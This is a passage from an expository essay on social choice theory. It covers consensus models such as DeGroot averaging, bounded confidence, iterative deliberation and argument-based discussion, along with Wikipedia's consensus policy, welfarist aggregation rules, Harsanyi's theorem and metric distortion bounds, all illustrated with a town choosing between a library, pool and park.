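Talking is supposed to prevent such deadlocks by changing what people want. The statistician Morris DeGroot, and separately the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, described one way this could happen. Each member gives an option a score and assigns every member, herself included, a weight that expresses her respect for that person's judgement. Her weights add up to 1. In each round she replaces her score with the weighted average of everyone's scores:

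xᵢ(new) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j.

Suppose Dina scores the pool at 10 and Eli scores it at 3. Dina gives herself a weight of 0.7 and Eli 0.3, while Eli gives Dina 0.4 and himself 0.6. After one round, Dina's score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9, and Eli's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8.

| Round | Dina | Eli | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 3 | 7 |
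| 1 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7.27 | 6.64 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 7.08 | 6.89 | 0.19 |

Each round shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size, so the scores converge to a common number x. Four times Dina's score plus three times Eli's is 49 in every round, so 7x = 49 and both scores approach 7. Dina's opening score counts for four sevenths of the result and Eli's for three sevenths, because Eli defers to Dina more than she defers to him. If they do the same for each building, they end up with identical scores and therefore identical rankings.

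Bradley's rough condition for convergence is that some member gives herself positive weight and every other member respects her, either directly or through a chain in which each person respects the next. Without such a member, convergence can fail in two ways. If Dina and Eli each gave all their weight to the other, they would swap scores for ever. If the supporters of the library and the pool gave each other no weight, each camp could agree internally, but the town would stay divided.

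The condition also allows an unattractive kind of consensus. If Dina gives herself a weight of 1 and Eli still gives her 0.4, the scores converge to 10, because Dina never moves and Eli moves closer to her every round. One stubborn member can pull an entire town to her opening position if everyone else listens to her at least indirectly and nobody else is equally stubborn.

On questions of fact, this might be acceptable. The weights reflect respect for someone's information or expertise, and Dina may have good reason to ignore Eli. Bradley shows that, in a simple two-person case, giving someone zero weight amounts to thinking their opinion is unrelated to the truth. But there is no correct answer to which building the town should choose, so residents need some other reason to give one another weight.

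Eli may give Dina's score some weight because he wants her to be happy. But then the least considerate resident has the most influence, because she changes her score least. Residents might instead owe every score, including their own, equal weight. Dina and Eli would then agree on 6.5 after one round, and the 100 residents would likewise agree on the average of their scores. The discussion would then just be a way to calculate an average. Averaging is itself an aggregation rule, and it assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, a comparison Arrow refused to make.

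Lehrer and Wagner claimed that repeated averaging is the only rational way to combine conflicting judgements. Bradley denies this even for questions of fact. In an example adapted from his, one resident knows that the town has won a grant for the pool but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the site has drainage. Another knows that the site has drainage but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the town has won the grant. Both therefore put the chance of having the grant and the drainage at 30%, and any weighted average of their estimates is also 30%. Yet if each trusts what the other has seen, both should become certain that the town has the two. Averaging also ignores where opinions come from. Two scientists who ran separate experiments provide more evidence than two who report on the same one, but the formula uses only their conclusions and their weights.

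### Who moves, and towards what

People may also refuse to listen to anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. In the "bounded confidence" model that *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* adapts, members speak in turn, and a listener moves towards the speaker only if their scores differ by no more than a set limit.

The order in which people speak can decide whether a group ever agrees. Suppose three residents score the pool at 10, 8 and 3. Each listens only to speakers whose scores are within 5 points of their own, and moves halfway toward them. If the resident at 10 speaks first, the one at 8 moves to 9. The resident at 3 is now at least 6 points from the other two, so neither side will ever listen to the other. If the resident at 3 speaks first, the one at 8 moves to 5.5. If that resident speaks next, the one at 10 moves to 7.75 and the one at 3 moves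 to 4.25. All three are now close enough to listen to one another, and further rounds bring them together. In the paper, deliberation complements voting because deliberation doesn't guarantee unanimity.

Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon (2021), in *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation*, make the much more optimistic assumption that no member refuses to compromise. In every round, a voting rule picks a provisional result, and then every member moves a small step towards it. If the process stops, everyone agrees.

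Even this can fail. For example, three members might each propose changes to three budgets and measure disagreement by the largest gap on any one budget. They start at (−4, 2, 2), (2, −4, 2) and (2, 2, −4), and they move towards the average, which is (0, 0, 0). Each can get 1 closer to it by adding 1 to all three of their figures. But when they all do this, the average moves to (1, 1, 1), and they are as far from it as before. They can repeat this for ever without agreeing.

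Consensus is easier to guarantee for rankings. If a step means swapping two neighbouring states, Ben Zvi and colleagues prove that the process always reaches consensus when the voting rule is Kemeny's, the Borda count or a count of first choices. Under Kemeny's rule, the consensus is always the ranking selected at the start, because every member moves directly towards it and it therefore remains the closest to them overall. The town's Kemeny ranking is BCA, and the residents furthest from it, the 24 who rank the buildings ACB, are three swaps away. After three rounds, everybody ranks the pool first.

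With the Borda count, the same residents would all end up ranking the park first. With first choices, the result depends on the first move of the 20 residents who rank the buildings CBA. They can get one swap closer to the provisional result, ABC, by moving to CAB or to BCA. If they all choose CAB, the library keeps its lead and everyone eventually ranks it first. If they all choose BCA, the pool gets 51 first choices to the library's 49, and everyone moves towards ranking the pool first.

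| Rule that sets the direction | Ranking at the start | What everyone finally ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | ABC | Library or pool |
| Kemeny | BCA | Pool |
| Borda | CBA | Park |

The residents end up agreeing completely, but the rule determines what they agree on. Consensus was supposed to make the choice of rule unnecessary, and here it doesn't. A real discussion needn't use a formal rule. But if people tend to drift towards whichever option seems to be leading, the outcome can depend on whether the chair reports first choices or head-to-head comparisons.

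### Running out of arguments

In these models people respond to one another's positions, and reasons don't appear at all. Chung and Duggan model the reasons directly. An argument, in their sense, is a standard for comparing options, and in the main case each argument ranks all the options without ties. Their example is a family choosing a car by three standards:

| Argument | Best | Middle | Worst |
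|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Cost | Minivan | Sports car | Sedan |
| Performance | Sports car | Sedan | Minivan |

These are the rankings of Condorcet's cycle, with arguments in place of voters. Chung and Duggan compare three ways of conducting the discussion.

In a *myopic discussion*, an option can replace the current one whenever there is an argument for choosing it over the current one, and people can reuse arguments without limit. The family can go from the sports car to the minivan because it uses less fuel, then to the sedan because it uses even less, and then back to the sports car because it is cheaper than the sedan. If every argument keeps coming up, the discussion can settle only on an option that no argument counts against. The family has no such option, so its discussion never ends.

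In a *constructive discussion*, once participants have used an argument to support one option, they can use it again only to introduce an option that ranks higher by that argument. With a finite number of options, the discussion must therefore end, and it ends with an option that ranks first by at least one argument. But any of the three cars can be that option. If the family applies cost first, then performance and then fuel economy, each time choosing the best car by that standard, it ends with the sedan. If cost comes last, it ends with the minivan.

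A *debate* follows the same restriction, but two people with opposite preferences take turns choosing which option and argument to put forward. Suppose the wife likes the sports car best and the minivan least, and the husband has the reverse ranking. Oddly, the wife begins by proposing the minivan, citing its low cost. This uses up the cost argument, so no one can use it again to bring the minivan back. The husband responds by proposing the sports car for its performance, which uses up that argument. The only argument left is fuel economy, which favors the sedan, so they choose the sedan.

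Of the three kinds of discussion, only debate always has a unique result that doesn't depend on where the discussion starts. With an odd number of arguments, the result is the median of the options the arguments most favour, ordered by the two debaters' opposed preferences. With an even number, the person who speaks first may have a slight advantage. Chung and Duggan conclude that an outcome reached by debate has a better democratic justification than one reached by the other two kinds, because it is a compromise and also the best option by at least one standard.

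That conclusion depends heavily on the list of arguments. If the wife persuades her husband to treat acceleration, top speed and handling as three arguments instead of one, and the sports car comes first on each, then three of the five arguments favour it. It becomes the median, and she gets her first choice. This is the problem of clones again, applied to arguments. The model also has only two debaters, who know every argument and foresee every move, whereas the town has 100 residents with five different rankings.

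The agreement is also weaker than Cohen's ideal suggests. The husband still prefers the minivan when the debate ends, but he has stopped objecting because the rules leave him no argument that would help.

### Leaving the status quo together

*United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) sets a community the less demanding goal of finding a proposal that as many members as possible prefer to the status quo. Members form coalitions around proposals, and each member will support any proposal she prefers to the status quo if it seems likely to attract many others. A discussion succeeds when everyone who approves of a proposal has joined its coalition and no other proposal is approved by more members.

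An example with three residents, adapted from theirs, shows why some discussions get stuck. The first resident would accept a market or a garden, the second a garden or a playground, and the third a garden, a playground or a car park. Currently, the first supports the market and the other two support the playground. The first won't join the other two because she prefers the empty site to a playground, and they won't join her because they prefer the empty site to a market. All three would accept the garden, but none is supporting it.

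These three are stuck if members can only switch coalitions one at a time, or if coalitions can only adopt each other's proposals. They succeed if two coalitions can *merge* behind a new proposal. With a *compromise*, members of different coalitions can unite behind a new proposal even if others in their coalitions refuse to join.

How much flexibility a community needs depends on the range of proposals. In the model, a member approves of every proposal that is closer to her position than the status quo is. Elkind and colleagues prove that if all proposals lie on one line, whole coalitions need only adopt each other's proposals. With two or more dimensions, even merging can fail, but compromises between two coalitions always succeed if there are enough proposals to choose from. When the choice consists of several yes-or-no questions, a compromise may have to involve as many coalitions as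 there are questions.

These discussions always end, but they may take a long time. With 100 members, merging takes at most 10,000 moves, while the proven limit for compromises is 100¹⁰⁰ moves. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) divides the discussion into bargaining between pairs of members, who fall back on the previous pair's result if they can't agree.

Since a proposal doesn't need everyone's support, the neighbour who likes the site empty can no longer block the other 99, which is an improvement on unanimity. But the model only compares each proposal with the status quo. If all 100 residents prefer each of the three buildings to an empty site, the library, the pool and the park tie as the most popular proposals. The discussion then succeeds whichever one everybody supports, so the model doesn't determine which the town should build.

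### Agreement by following a leader

List (2007), in *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments*, shows that few forms of discussion can always end in agreement while treating each question on its merits. Under a few plausible conditions, his theorem says, discussion changes nobody's ranking. This is a special case of a result about judgements in general. A judgement means accepting or rejecting a claim, and a ranking is a set of judgements of the form "x is preferable to y."

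Logical links between claims cause the trouble. Suppose three residents disagree about the pool as follows:

| | The pool would pay its way | If it would, the town should build it | The town should build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second resident | Yes | No | No |
| Third resident | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each resident's opinions are consistent. If everyone went along with the majority on each claim, they would all hold the same contradictory opinions.

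The theorem's conditions are the same as those for rankings, except that consistent and complete sets of judgements replace rankings, and claims replace pairs of states. Final judgements on a claim must therefore depend only on initial judgements on that claim. For some sets of claims, the pattern of dependence must also be the same for every claim. If the claims are linked in certain ways, these conditions again imply that nobody changes her mind about anything.

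Someone who values consensus might give up the condition that a member's own initial judgements must matter. Under the remaining conditions, each member can adopt the judgements of one fixed person, who may be someone else. If the discussion must also always end in agreement, that person has to be the same for everybody. The community then reaches consensus by following a leader who has the same role as Arrow's dictator. List calls this ironic because people often propose consensus as the solution to Arrow's problem.

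Letting members suspend judgement doesn't help much either. If their final judgements need only be consistent and include everything they imply, each member has a fixed group of peers and keeps only those of her judgements that every peer shares, so nobody acquires a new opinion. If each resident's peer group were the whole town, all 100 would end up with no opinion on how any two of the buildings compare. They would agree with each other but still couldn't choose a building.

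List again avoids the problem by dropping the claim-by-claim condition, so that people can consider related claims together. For example, the three residents could follow the majority on the first two claims and conclude that the town should build the pool. This gives them a consistent shared view, though two of them began by rejecting that conclusion. But if they started with the last claim, they would follow the majority against building the pool. They would then accept the majority's view that the town should build it if it would pay its way, and infer that it wouldn't pay its way.

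Considering claims together also creates opportunities to mislead. If the residents discuss the claims in the order of the table, the second resident can prevent the pool from being built by pretending to believe it would lose money. The majority would then reject the first claim, the second claim would no longer support building the pool, and the majority's opposition to the pool would prevail. List accepts this risk because a discussion that never changes anyone's mind is useless, even if nobody can manipulate it. He also questions whether consensus is always desirable.

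### Who says there is a consensus?

Somebody usually has to run the discussion, and that person may have a great deal of power. *Unleashing the Transformative Power of Deliberation With Contextual Citizens* (Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot, 2024) presents a model in which people facing a yes-or-no decision can agree without learning any new facts, by trying out one another's ways of thinking about it. For example, someone who judges a carbon budget by its effect on personal liberty might consider it from an environmental point of view and come back with a different opinion. In the simplest case, two people who start out opposed can reach agreement with a probability of up to 3/4 if their ways of thinking are as unrelated as possible.

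The model uses mathematics from quantum mechanics, and opinions in it change partly at random. Reaching agreement requires a facilitator to decide who considers which point of view and when. Sometimes the facilitator can reach consensus fastest by overturning the initial majority. Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot assume that the facilitator is benevolent and set aside the risk of manipulation. A town that used such a process would need a way to check that assumption.

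Wikipedia's volunteer editors use this approach at scale. The site's policy is to settle editorial disputes by consensus, which "does not require unanimity" and isn't "the result of a vote." Ideally nobody objects, but editors may have to accept "as wide an agreement as can be reached." Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in its early years, quotes and attacks this policy in *End decision-making by “consensus”*.

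He says that consensus originally had a narrower meaning. Editors only had to agree on a text that described each side of a controversy fairly, which they could do even if they disagreed about the controversy itself. This works for an encyclopedia, where one article can present several views, but the town can't use it because its site has room for only one building.

Sanger thinks the idea failed within a year even on Wikipedia, because some people wouldn't let their opponents have a say. He claims that experienced editors and administrators now choose one view, or a few, and declare it the consensus. In his account, the result depends on which side has more senior editors, and the word "consensus" hides the losers' dissent. He offers little systematic evidence of how often this happens, and much of his essay rests on his own experience. But the policy leaves room for it. If a consensus is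 neither unanimous nor the result of a count, somebody has to judge whether the agreement is wide enough, and those who disagree with that judgement have no count to cite against it.

A reader who replied to the essay defends the word "consensus," arguing that dictionaries also define it as general agreement, so it fits Wikipedia's process as long as editors really seek the widest agreement they can get. Sanger answers that a group can claim a consensus only if it could have failed to reach one. This is a fair test, but Wikipedia can partly meet it, because its discussions sometimes end with a finding of "no consensus." In a dispute over deleting an article, this finding normally means that the article stays, keeping the status quo as unanimity would.

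Defenders can add that counting votes would be worse. Anyone can open several accounts or recruit friends for a vote, so a rule that weighs arguments protects the encyclopedia from whoever brings the most people. Sanger's own proposals support this point, since he would set up a committee of people whose identities Wikipedia has checked before letting editors vote.

Most Wikipedia edits involve no discussion. An edit is presumed to have consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it, so silence counts as assent. NATO uses a more formal version, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Such rules save time when nobody minds, but they require opponents, rather than supporters, to speak up. A resident who stayed at home would block the pool if the town required everyone to say yes, but would help to approve it if only objectors had to come forward.

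People may keep quiet because they agree, but also because they didn't notice the proposal, are tired of arguing or don't want to look obstructive. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) warns that social pressure can produce a "corrupted consensus" that doesn't reflect what members really want. A secret ballot would protect a shy objector, but it would stop her neighbours from learning her objection and trying to address it.

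Another reader of Sanger's essay says that poor material can stay in a Wikipedia article for years because nobody examines it, while someone who tries to improve it is held to the strictest reading of every rule. This is one person's impression, but it is what we should expect if old text counts as approved when no one objects and any objection can hold up new text.

Sanger suggests some possible replacements for consensus but declines to recommend a single one. A randomly selected part of the committee could settle disputes by majority vote, or Wikipedia could weight the votes as the social network X does for its Community Notes, which add context to posts. He would also make the two sides spend at least 24 hours trying to agree on what they disagree about, a modest attempt at meta-agreement. The committee would then vote, and its members would have to defend their way of counting to the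 losing side.

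## The welfarist view: strength of preference must count

Voters on the losing side can accept that the count was fair and still point out that they had more at stake. The neighbour who wanted the site left empty might lose years of quiet, while each of the other 99 residents would gain an occasional swim. Unanimity would let her block the pool and majority rule would give her one vote, regardless of how much she stood to lose. Welfarists think a collective ranking is justified by how well off the members would be in each state. On this view, the town has to ask how much each resident would gain or lose, as well as which option she would put first.

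### What Arrow left out

Arrow's theorem assumes that members submit only rankings. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains how economists came to accept that restriction. Jeremy Bentham, a contemporary of Borda and Condorcet, judged policies by adding up everyone's utility, and most welfare economists did the same until the 1930s. Then Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind." Economists continued with only each person's ranking, which, Sen observes, gave them about as much information as ballots would.

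Sen attributed Arrow's result to this shortage of information. In 1970 he replaced each member's ranking with a welfare function and kept Arrow's other conditions. Member i's welfare function Wᵢ gives every state x a number Wᵢ(x), and a rule turns the list of all members' functions into a collective ranking.

Sen proved that the impossibility remains if strength of preference is measurable within each person but not comparable between people. We can then change the units and starting point of each member's scale separately, like switching one thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If a member scores two states at 9 and 2, a different scale could show the same preferences as 5.1 and 5, or as any other two numbers in the same order. Independence lets the rule use only the scores of the two states it is comparing, so it can use only their order, and Arrow's proof works as before.

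### What has to be comparable

The way out is to allow comparisons between members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several kinds, each of which makes different rules possible:

| What people can compare | Example | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between members | Ida prefers the pool to the park | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels of welfare | Ida would be worse off with the pool than Joe with the park | Maximin: rank states by the welfare of the worst-off member |
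| Gains and losses | Ida would gain twice as much from the change as Joe would lose | Utilitarian sum: rank states by total welfare |
| Levels, gains and a common zero | Ida's welfare would be twice Joe's | Prioritarian sum: add up Wᵢ(x)ʳ, with r between 0 and 1 |

The prioritarian rule gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Maximin resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied his to "primary goods" such as income, not to welfare.

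The Nash product, which comes from the theory of bargaining, takes a different approach. It multiplies the members' gains over some default state d:

(W₁(x) − W₁(d)) × (W₂(x) − W₂(d)) × … × (Wₙ(x) − Wₙ(d)).

If we change one member's units, every product changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, so the rule doesn't require comparing one member's strength of preference with another's. But it violates Arrow's independence condition, because the ranking of two states depends on how members feel about a third, the default. It is also useful only for states that everyone prefers to the default.

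Suppose three residents have the following welfare scores, with the empty site at 0 for each of them:

| | Library (A) | Pool (B) | Park (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Joe | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Kim | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | **20** | 16 | 12 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| Product | 48 | **96** | 64 |

Their rankings form Condorcet's cycle, so an even-handed rule that uses only rankings must produce a tie. The scores break the tie, but the winner depends on how they are combined. The library has the highest total because Ida would gain so much from it. The park is best for whoever is worst off. The pool has the highest product, which falls sharply when anyone gets very little.

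Changing Kim's scale shows what each rule depends on. If we write her scores in units a tenth of the size, they become 30, 20 and 40. The park now has the highest total, 48 to the library's 47, and maximin switches to the pool. The Nash product still picks the pool. If we instead add 10 to all of Kim's scores, including the one for the empty site, the order of the totals doesn't change, but maximin again switches to the pool. The utilitarian rule therefore requires a common unit, while maximin requires knowing who is worse off than whom.

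Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that when levels and gains are fully comparable but there is no common zero, a few further conditions leave only two kinds of rule, utilitarian and leximin. Leximin works like maximin but breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off member. The conditions require, among other things, that the rule treat members alike and ignore those who are indifferent between all the states. A town that accepts these conditions must give the worst-off either absolute priority or none. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, similarly objects that even when levels and differences are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

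If the scores share a common zero, the town can choose a rule in between, but it must then decide how much priority to give people with low scores. If it adds up the square roots of the scores, the library narrowly wins, 6.73 to 6.69, but if it adds up the cube roots, the pool wins, 5.08 to 4.96.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi thought he could show that the sum is the right rule. In work published in the 1950s, he measured strength of preference by people's attitudes to risk. Ida, for example, would be indifferent between getting the pool for certain and a lottery with a one-sixth chance of the library and a five-sixths chance of the park, since 1/6 × 16 + 5/6 × 4 = 6. Economists call numbers obtained this way von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

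Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about rankings of lotteries over a finite set of states, for a fixed population. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.
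2. Each member's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If some member also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a sum of the members' utilities, given a suitable choice of scale for each member.

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that two lotteries have the same overall value if they give every member the same expected utility. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of members' expected utilities. The first two premises imply that the value of a coin toss between two lotteries is halfway between their values, both for each member and overall. A function that preserves these halfway points is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The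 strict part of the third premise makes all the weights positive.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, however. Ida's attitudes to risk would be the same if we multiplied all her utilities by ten, so they don't determine how much she should count against Joe. A planner who counted Joe a thousand times as much as anyone else would satisfy all three premises. In his other main theorem, Harsanyi deals with this by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but believed people in this position would choose maximin.

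Sen and the economist John Weymark object that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare. Suppose each resident's welfare were the square of the utility that her choices between lotteries reveal. Adding utilities would then mean adding the square roots of welfare, and Harsanyi would have argued for a prioritarian rule. Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi couldn't have confused utility with some other well-defined quantity. On her account, he proposed a reasonable way to make such words precise and then showed what followed. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, though he has reservations about using it to defend Harsanyi.

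Greaves's reply seems right about what the word means, but defining the word doesn't explain why a resident's attitude to gambling should affect which building the town puts up.

The premises are also open to question. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the first is too strong for social choices. If the library and the pool produced the same total, Harsanyi's rule would rank a coin toss between them no higher than building either one for certain, although the coin toss gives both groups a chance. The third premise is doubtful when people agree only because they are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning.

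### Can anyone make the comparison?

Every rule in the table that escapes Arrow's theorem compares people in some way, and Harsanyi needs such a comparison to set the weights. Arrow, like Robbins, held that these comparisons have "no meaning."

How serious this objection is depends on what welfare is. If it is a feeling, Robbins has a point, since nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, the town could give each resident's best state a 1 and her worst a 0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts that this makes comparisons meaningful but doubts that they are fair. Someone content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, although the second person costs far more to please.

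This method also makes the result depend on which states are on the list. For Ida, Joe and Kim, with only the three buildings listed, the library comes first with 1.5 and the pool last with 1.17. If we add the empty site, which all three people like least, the pool rises to tie with the library for first at 1.875 each.

Comparisons are easier when welfare means resources or what a person is able to do. The town does not need to know what anyone thinks or feels to find out which children have nowhere quiet to study. But this no longer measures strength of preference, since a resident who has a study at home might still want the library passionately.

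Another reply is that the comparisons don't need to be precise. Sen has long defended partial comparability, in which we know only roughly how one person's units relate to another's. Suppose the town trusts the scale for Ida and Joe but is unsure about Kim's, so that her true scores might be s times those in the table. The totals are then 17 + 3s for the library, 14 + 2s for the pool and 8 + 4s for the park. The library has the highest total whenever s is below 9, so the residents could disagree widely about how strongly Kim feels and still agree on the utilitarian's choice.

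The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award notes that refusing to compare different people's welfare made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality. Arrow himself quoted an epitaph in which Martin Engelbrodde asks God to show him the mercy that he would show if he were God and God were Martin Engelbrodde. Imagining oneself in someone else's place is an ordinary part of moral thinking, and it is hard to believe that every judgement made this way is meaningless.

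These replies don't answer a practical version of the objection. If the town asks residents for scores and adds them up, anyone can exaggerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore finds Arrow's restriction more plausible for voting, where rankings may be the only information anyone can collect, than for a planner assessing welfare with other evidence.

### Is the total a right answer?

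Mulligan's alderman wanted the city to build whatever would make people happier. If a welfare total exists, the alderman may seem to have found a ground truth.

The total resembles a ground truth in one respect, which is that it doesn't depend on the voting procedure, so a procedure can get it wrong. But if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the total changes when the residents' preferences change, whereas a defendant's guilt doesn't change with preferences. And even if everyone accepts every score in the table for Ida, Joe and Kim, they can still disagree about whether to add the scores, multiply them or look only at the lowest, and no further fact about the three people would settle that. A community that has already chosen the sum can treat the total as a target and ask how close its voting rule comes to it.

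### What a ranking hides

In 2006, the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of how badly a rule can do when it uses only rankings. For any profile and any costs that fit the rankings, divide the total cost of the state the rule picks by the lowest total cost possible. Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take.

The most successful version treats members and states as points in a space and measures how bad a state is for a member by the distance between them. The distances are unknown, and the only assumptions are that members rank nearer states higher and that distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

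In the town's original profile, the pool beats the library 51 to 49. Put the library (A) at 0 on a line and the pool (B) at 1. Suppose the 49 who prefer the library are at 0 and the 51 who prefer the pool are just past the midpoint, so that they barely care:

| | Cost to the 49 | Cost to the 51 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0 | about 25.5 | about 25.5 |
| Pool | 49 | about 25.5 | about 74.5 |

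The majority picks the pool, at about 2.9 times the cost of the library. The ballots would be the same if the 51 voters in the majority were the ones who felt strongly.

With two states, majority voting can't do much worse than this. Let D be the distance between the states. Members who voted for the winner are at least D/2 from the loser, since otherwise they would be nearer to the loser. They make up at least half of the n members, so the members' total distance from the loser is at least nD/4. Choosing the winner instead increases the distance only for the other members, who number at most n/2, and by at most D for each. The increase is at most nD/2, which is at most twice the total distance from the loser, so the total distance from the winner is at most three times the total distance from the loser. The same argument covers a Condorcet winner among any number of states, because it beats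 the state with the smallest total distance in a pairwise vote.

No rule that avoids chance can guarantee a total distance between the voters and the chosen option of less than three times the lowest possible. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) gives the standard example of two voters who disagree about two options. Either voter might be located at her favourite option while the other is midway between the two. Whichever option the rule picks, the other might have a third of its total distance. A coin toss does better here, since its expected total distance is twice the lowest.

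Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a rule can still achieve a distortion of 3 when there are many states and no Condorcet winner. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) singles out a particularly simple rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto. Each state starts with one point for every first choice. The members then take turns removing a point from whichever state they like least among those that still have points, and the last state with a point wins. In the town, the library starts with 44 points, but 51 residents rank it last, so it can't win. Whether the pool or the park wins depends on the order in which residents take their turns. The guarantee covers both, so distortion doesn't settle which of them should win.

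Rules that use chance can achieve a distortion below 3. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its favourite has a distortion of 3 − 2/n, or 2.98 for 100 residents (*Distortion in Online Voting*, 2026). Researchers lowered the figure to 2.753 in 2024. In the second half of 2026 it fell to 2.5, and then Shah lowered it to 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proves that some rule achieves 2.1248, the best result so far. That is close to the limit, since no rule can do better than 2.11264. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, supplied central ideas for both this proof and Shah's.

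Their rule builds on the maximal lotteries that Kreweras and Fishburn studied. In a simple version, we draw two states from a lottery, let a challenger name a third, and ask a randomly chosen member for her favourite of the three. The lottery is stable if no challenger can win more than a third of the time. Drawing the winner from a stable lottery gives a distortion of 7/3. Cai and colleagues lower this to 2.1248 by refining the test a challenger must pass.

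Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, study rules that see only the share of votes in each pairwise contest. The table puts their results beside the others:

| What the rule uses | Best guarantee so far | No rule can do better than |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings, no chance | 3 | 3 |
| Full rankings and chance | 2.1248 | 2.11264 |
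| Pairwise vote shares, no chance | 3.8284 | 3.1828 |
| Pairwise vote shares and chance | 3 | 3 |

The Borda count and Plurality Veto both use more of the ballot than first choices, but the Borda count can't match Plurality Veto's guarantee because it uses only pairwise vote shares.

These guarantees rely heavily on distance. If members' utilities could be anything, one resident might care a million times as much as the rest, and her ballot would not show it. Shah notes that even if each member's utilities must add up to 1, the worst ratio grows roughly with the square of the number of states for rules without chance, and with its square root for rules with chance.

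Cai and colleagues reply that nobody has to believe in a particular map of the residents, because the guarantee holds for every map that fits the ballots. This answers the complaint that the map is made up, but it doesn't answer Robbins's objection. A mile is the same length for everyone, so the model assumes a common unit of cost. Minimizing total cost is also a goal that a supporter of maximin would reject. But the bounds still limit the cost to the worst-placed member. Ashish Goel, Reyna Hulett and Anilesh Krishnaswamy showed in 2018 that a rule within a factor of 3 of the lowest possible total cost is also within a factor of 5 of the lowest possible cost to that member.

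### Bargaining in pairs

Shah points out that asking a few questions about strength of preference alongside the rankings can reduce distortion sharply. Conversation may also reduce it, because people can tell one another how much they care. They can also suggest outcomes that nobody had put on the ballot.

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* relies on both. In each round, two randomly chosen members bargain, with the previous pair's outcome as the default. The model assumes that each pair reaches the outcome with the highest Nash product relative to that default.

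On a line, that outcome is the median of the current outcome and the two members' favourites. If the current budget for a park is 0 and the two members want 3 and 8, they settle on 3. If their favourites lie on opposite sides of the current budget, any change would hurt one of them, so the budget stays the same.

The main result covers median graphs, which are networks where, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest route between each pair. Lines, trees and grids are examples. As the rounds continue, the expected distortion approaches a limit of at most 1.208. It falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which require at most 20 people. In general metric spaces the guarantee is weaker, at 3.

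A town dividing a fund between books and sport comes close to the worst case when 71 residents want all of it spent on books and 29 want all of it spent on sport. Suppose the process starts at one extreme. It switches to books when it draws two supporters of books, and to sport when it draws two supporters of sport. In the long run, its outcome is books 86% of the time, because 0.71² is about six times 0.29². If each disappointed resident adds 1 to the total loss, the average loss is 35, against 29 for always choosing books, a ratio of 1.207.

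A simple vote would have done better here, because on a line the median favourite always has the lowest total distance from everyone's favourites. A town that can collect those favourites doesn't need this process. Its advantages are that a handful of people can carry it out and that it works when nobody can list the options. On median graphs, a rule that must choose some member's favourite can't guarantee a total distance less than twice the lowest possible, so finding outcomes between the favourites matters a good deal.

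The two people in a pair need to know only how they feel about the current outcome and the changes they discuss, and to reveal enough to each other to reach a bargain. They don't have to rank every possibility or know what the rest of the town wants, and the organiser doesn't need to know the options. They don't have to compare their welfare either, because the units used for each person don't affect which bargain maximises the Nash product. Welfare has to be compared between people only when someone adds up the distances to judge the result.

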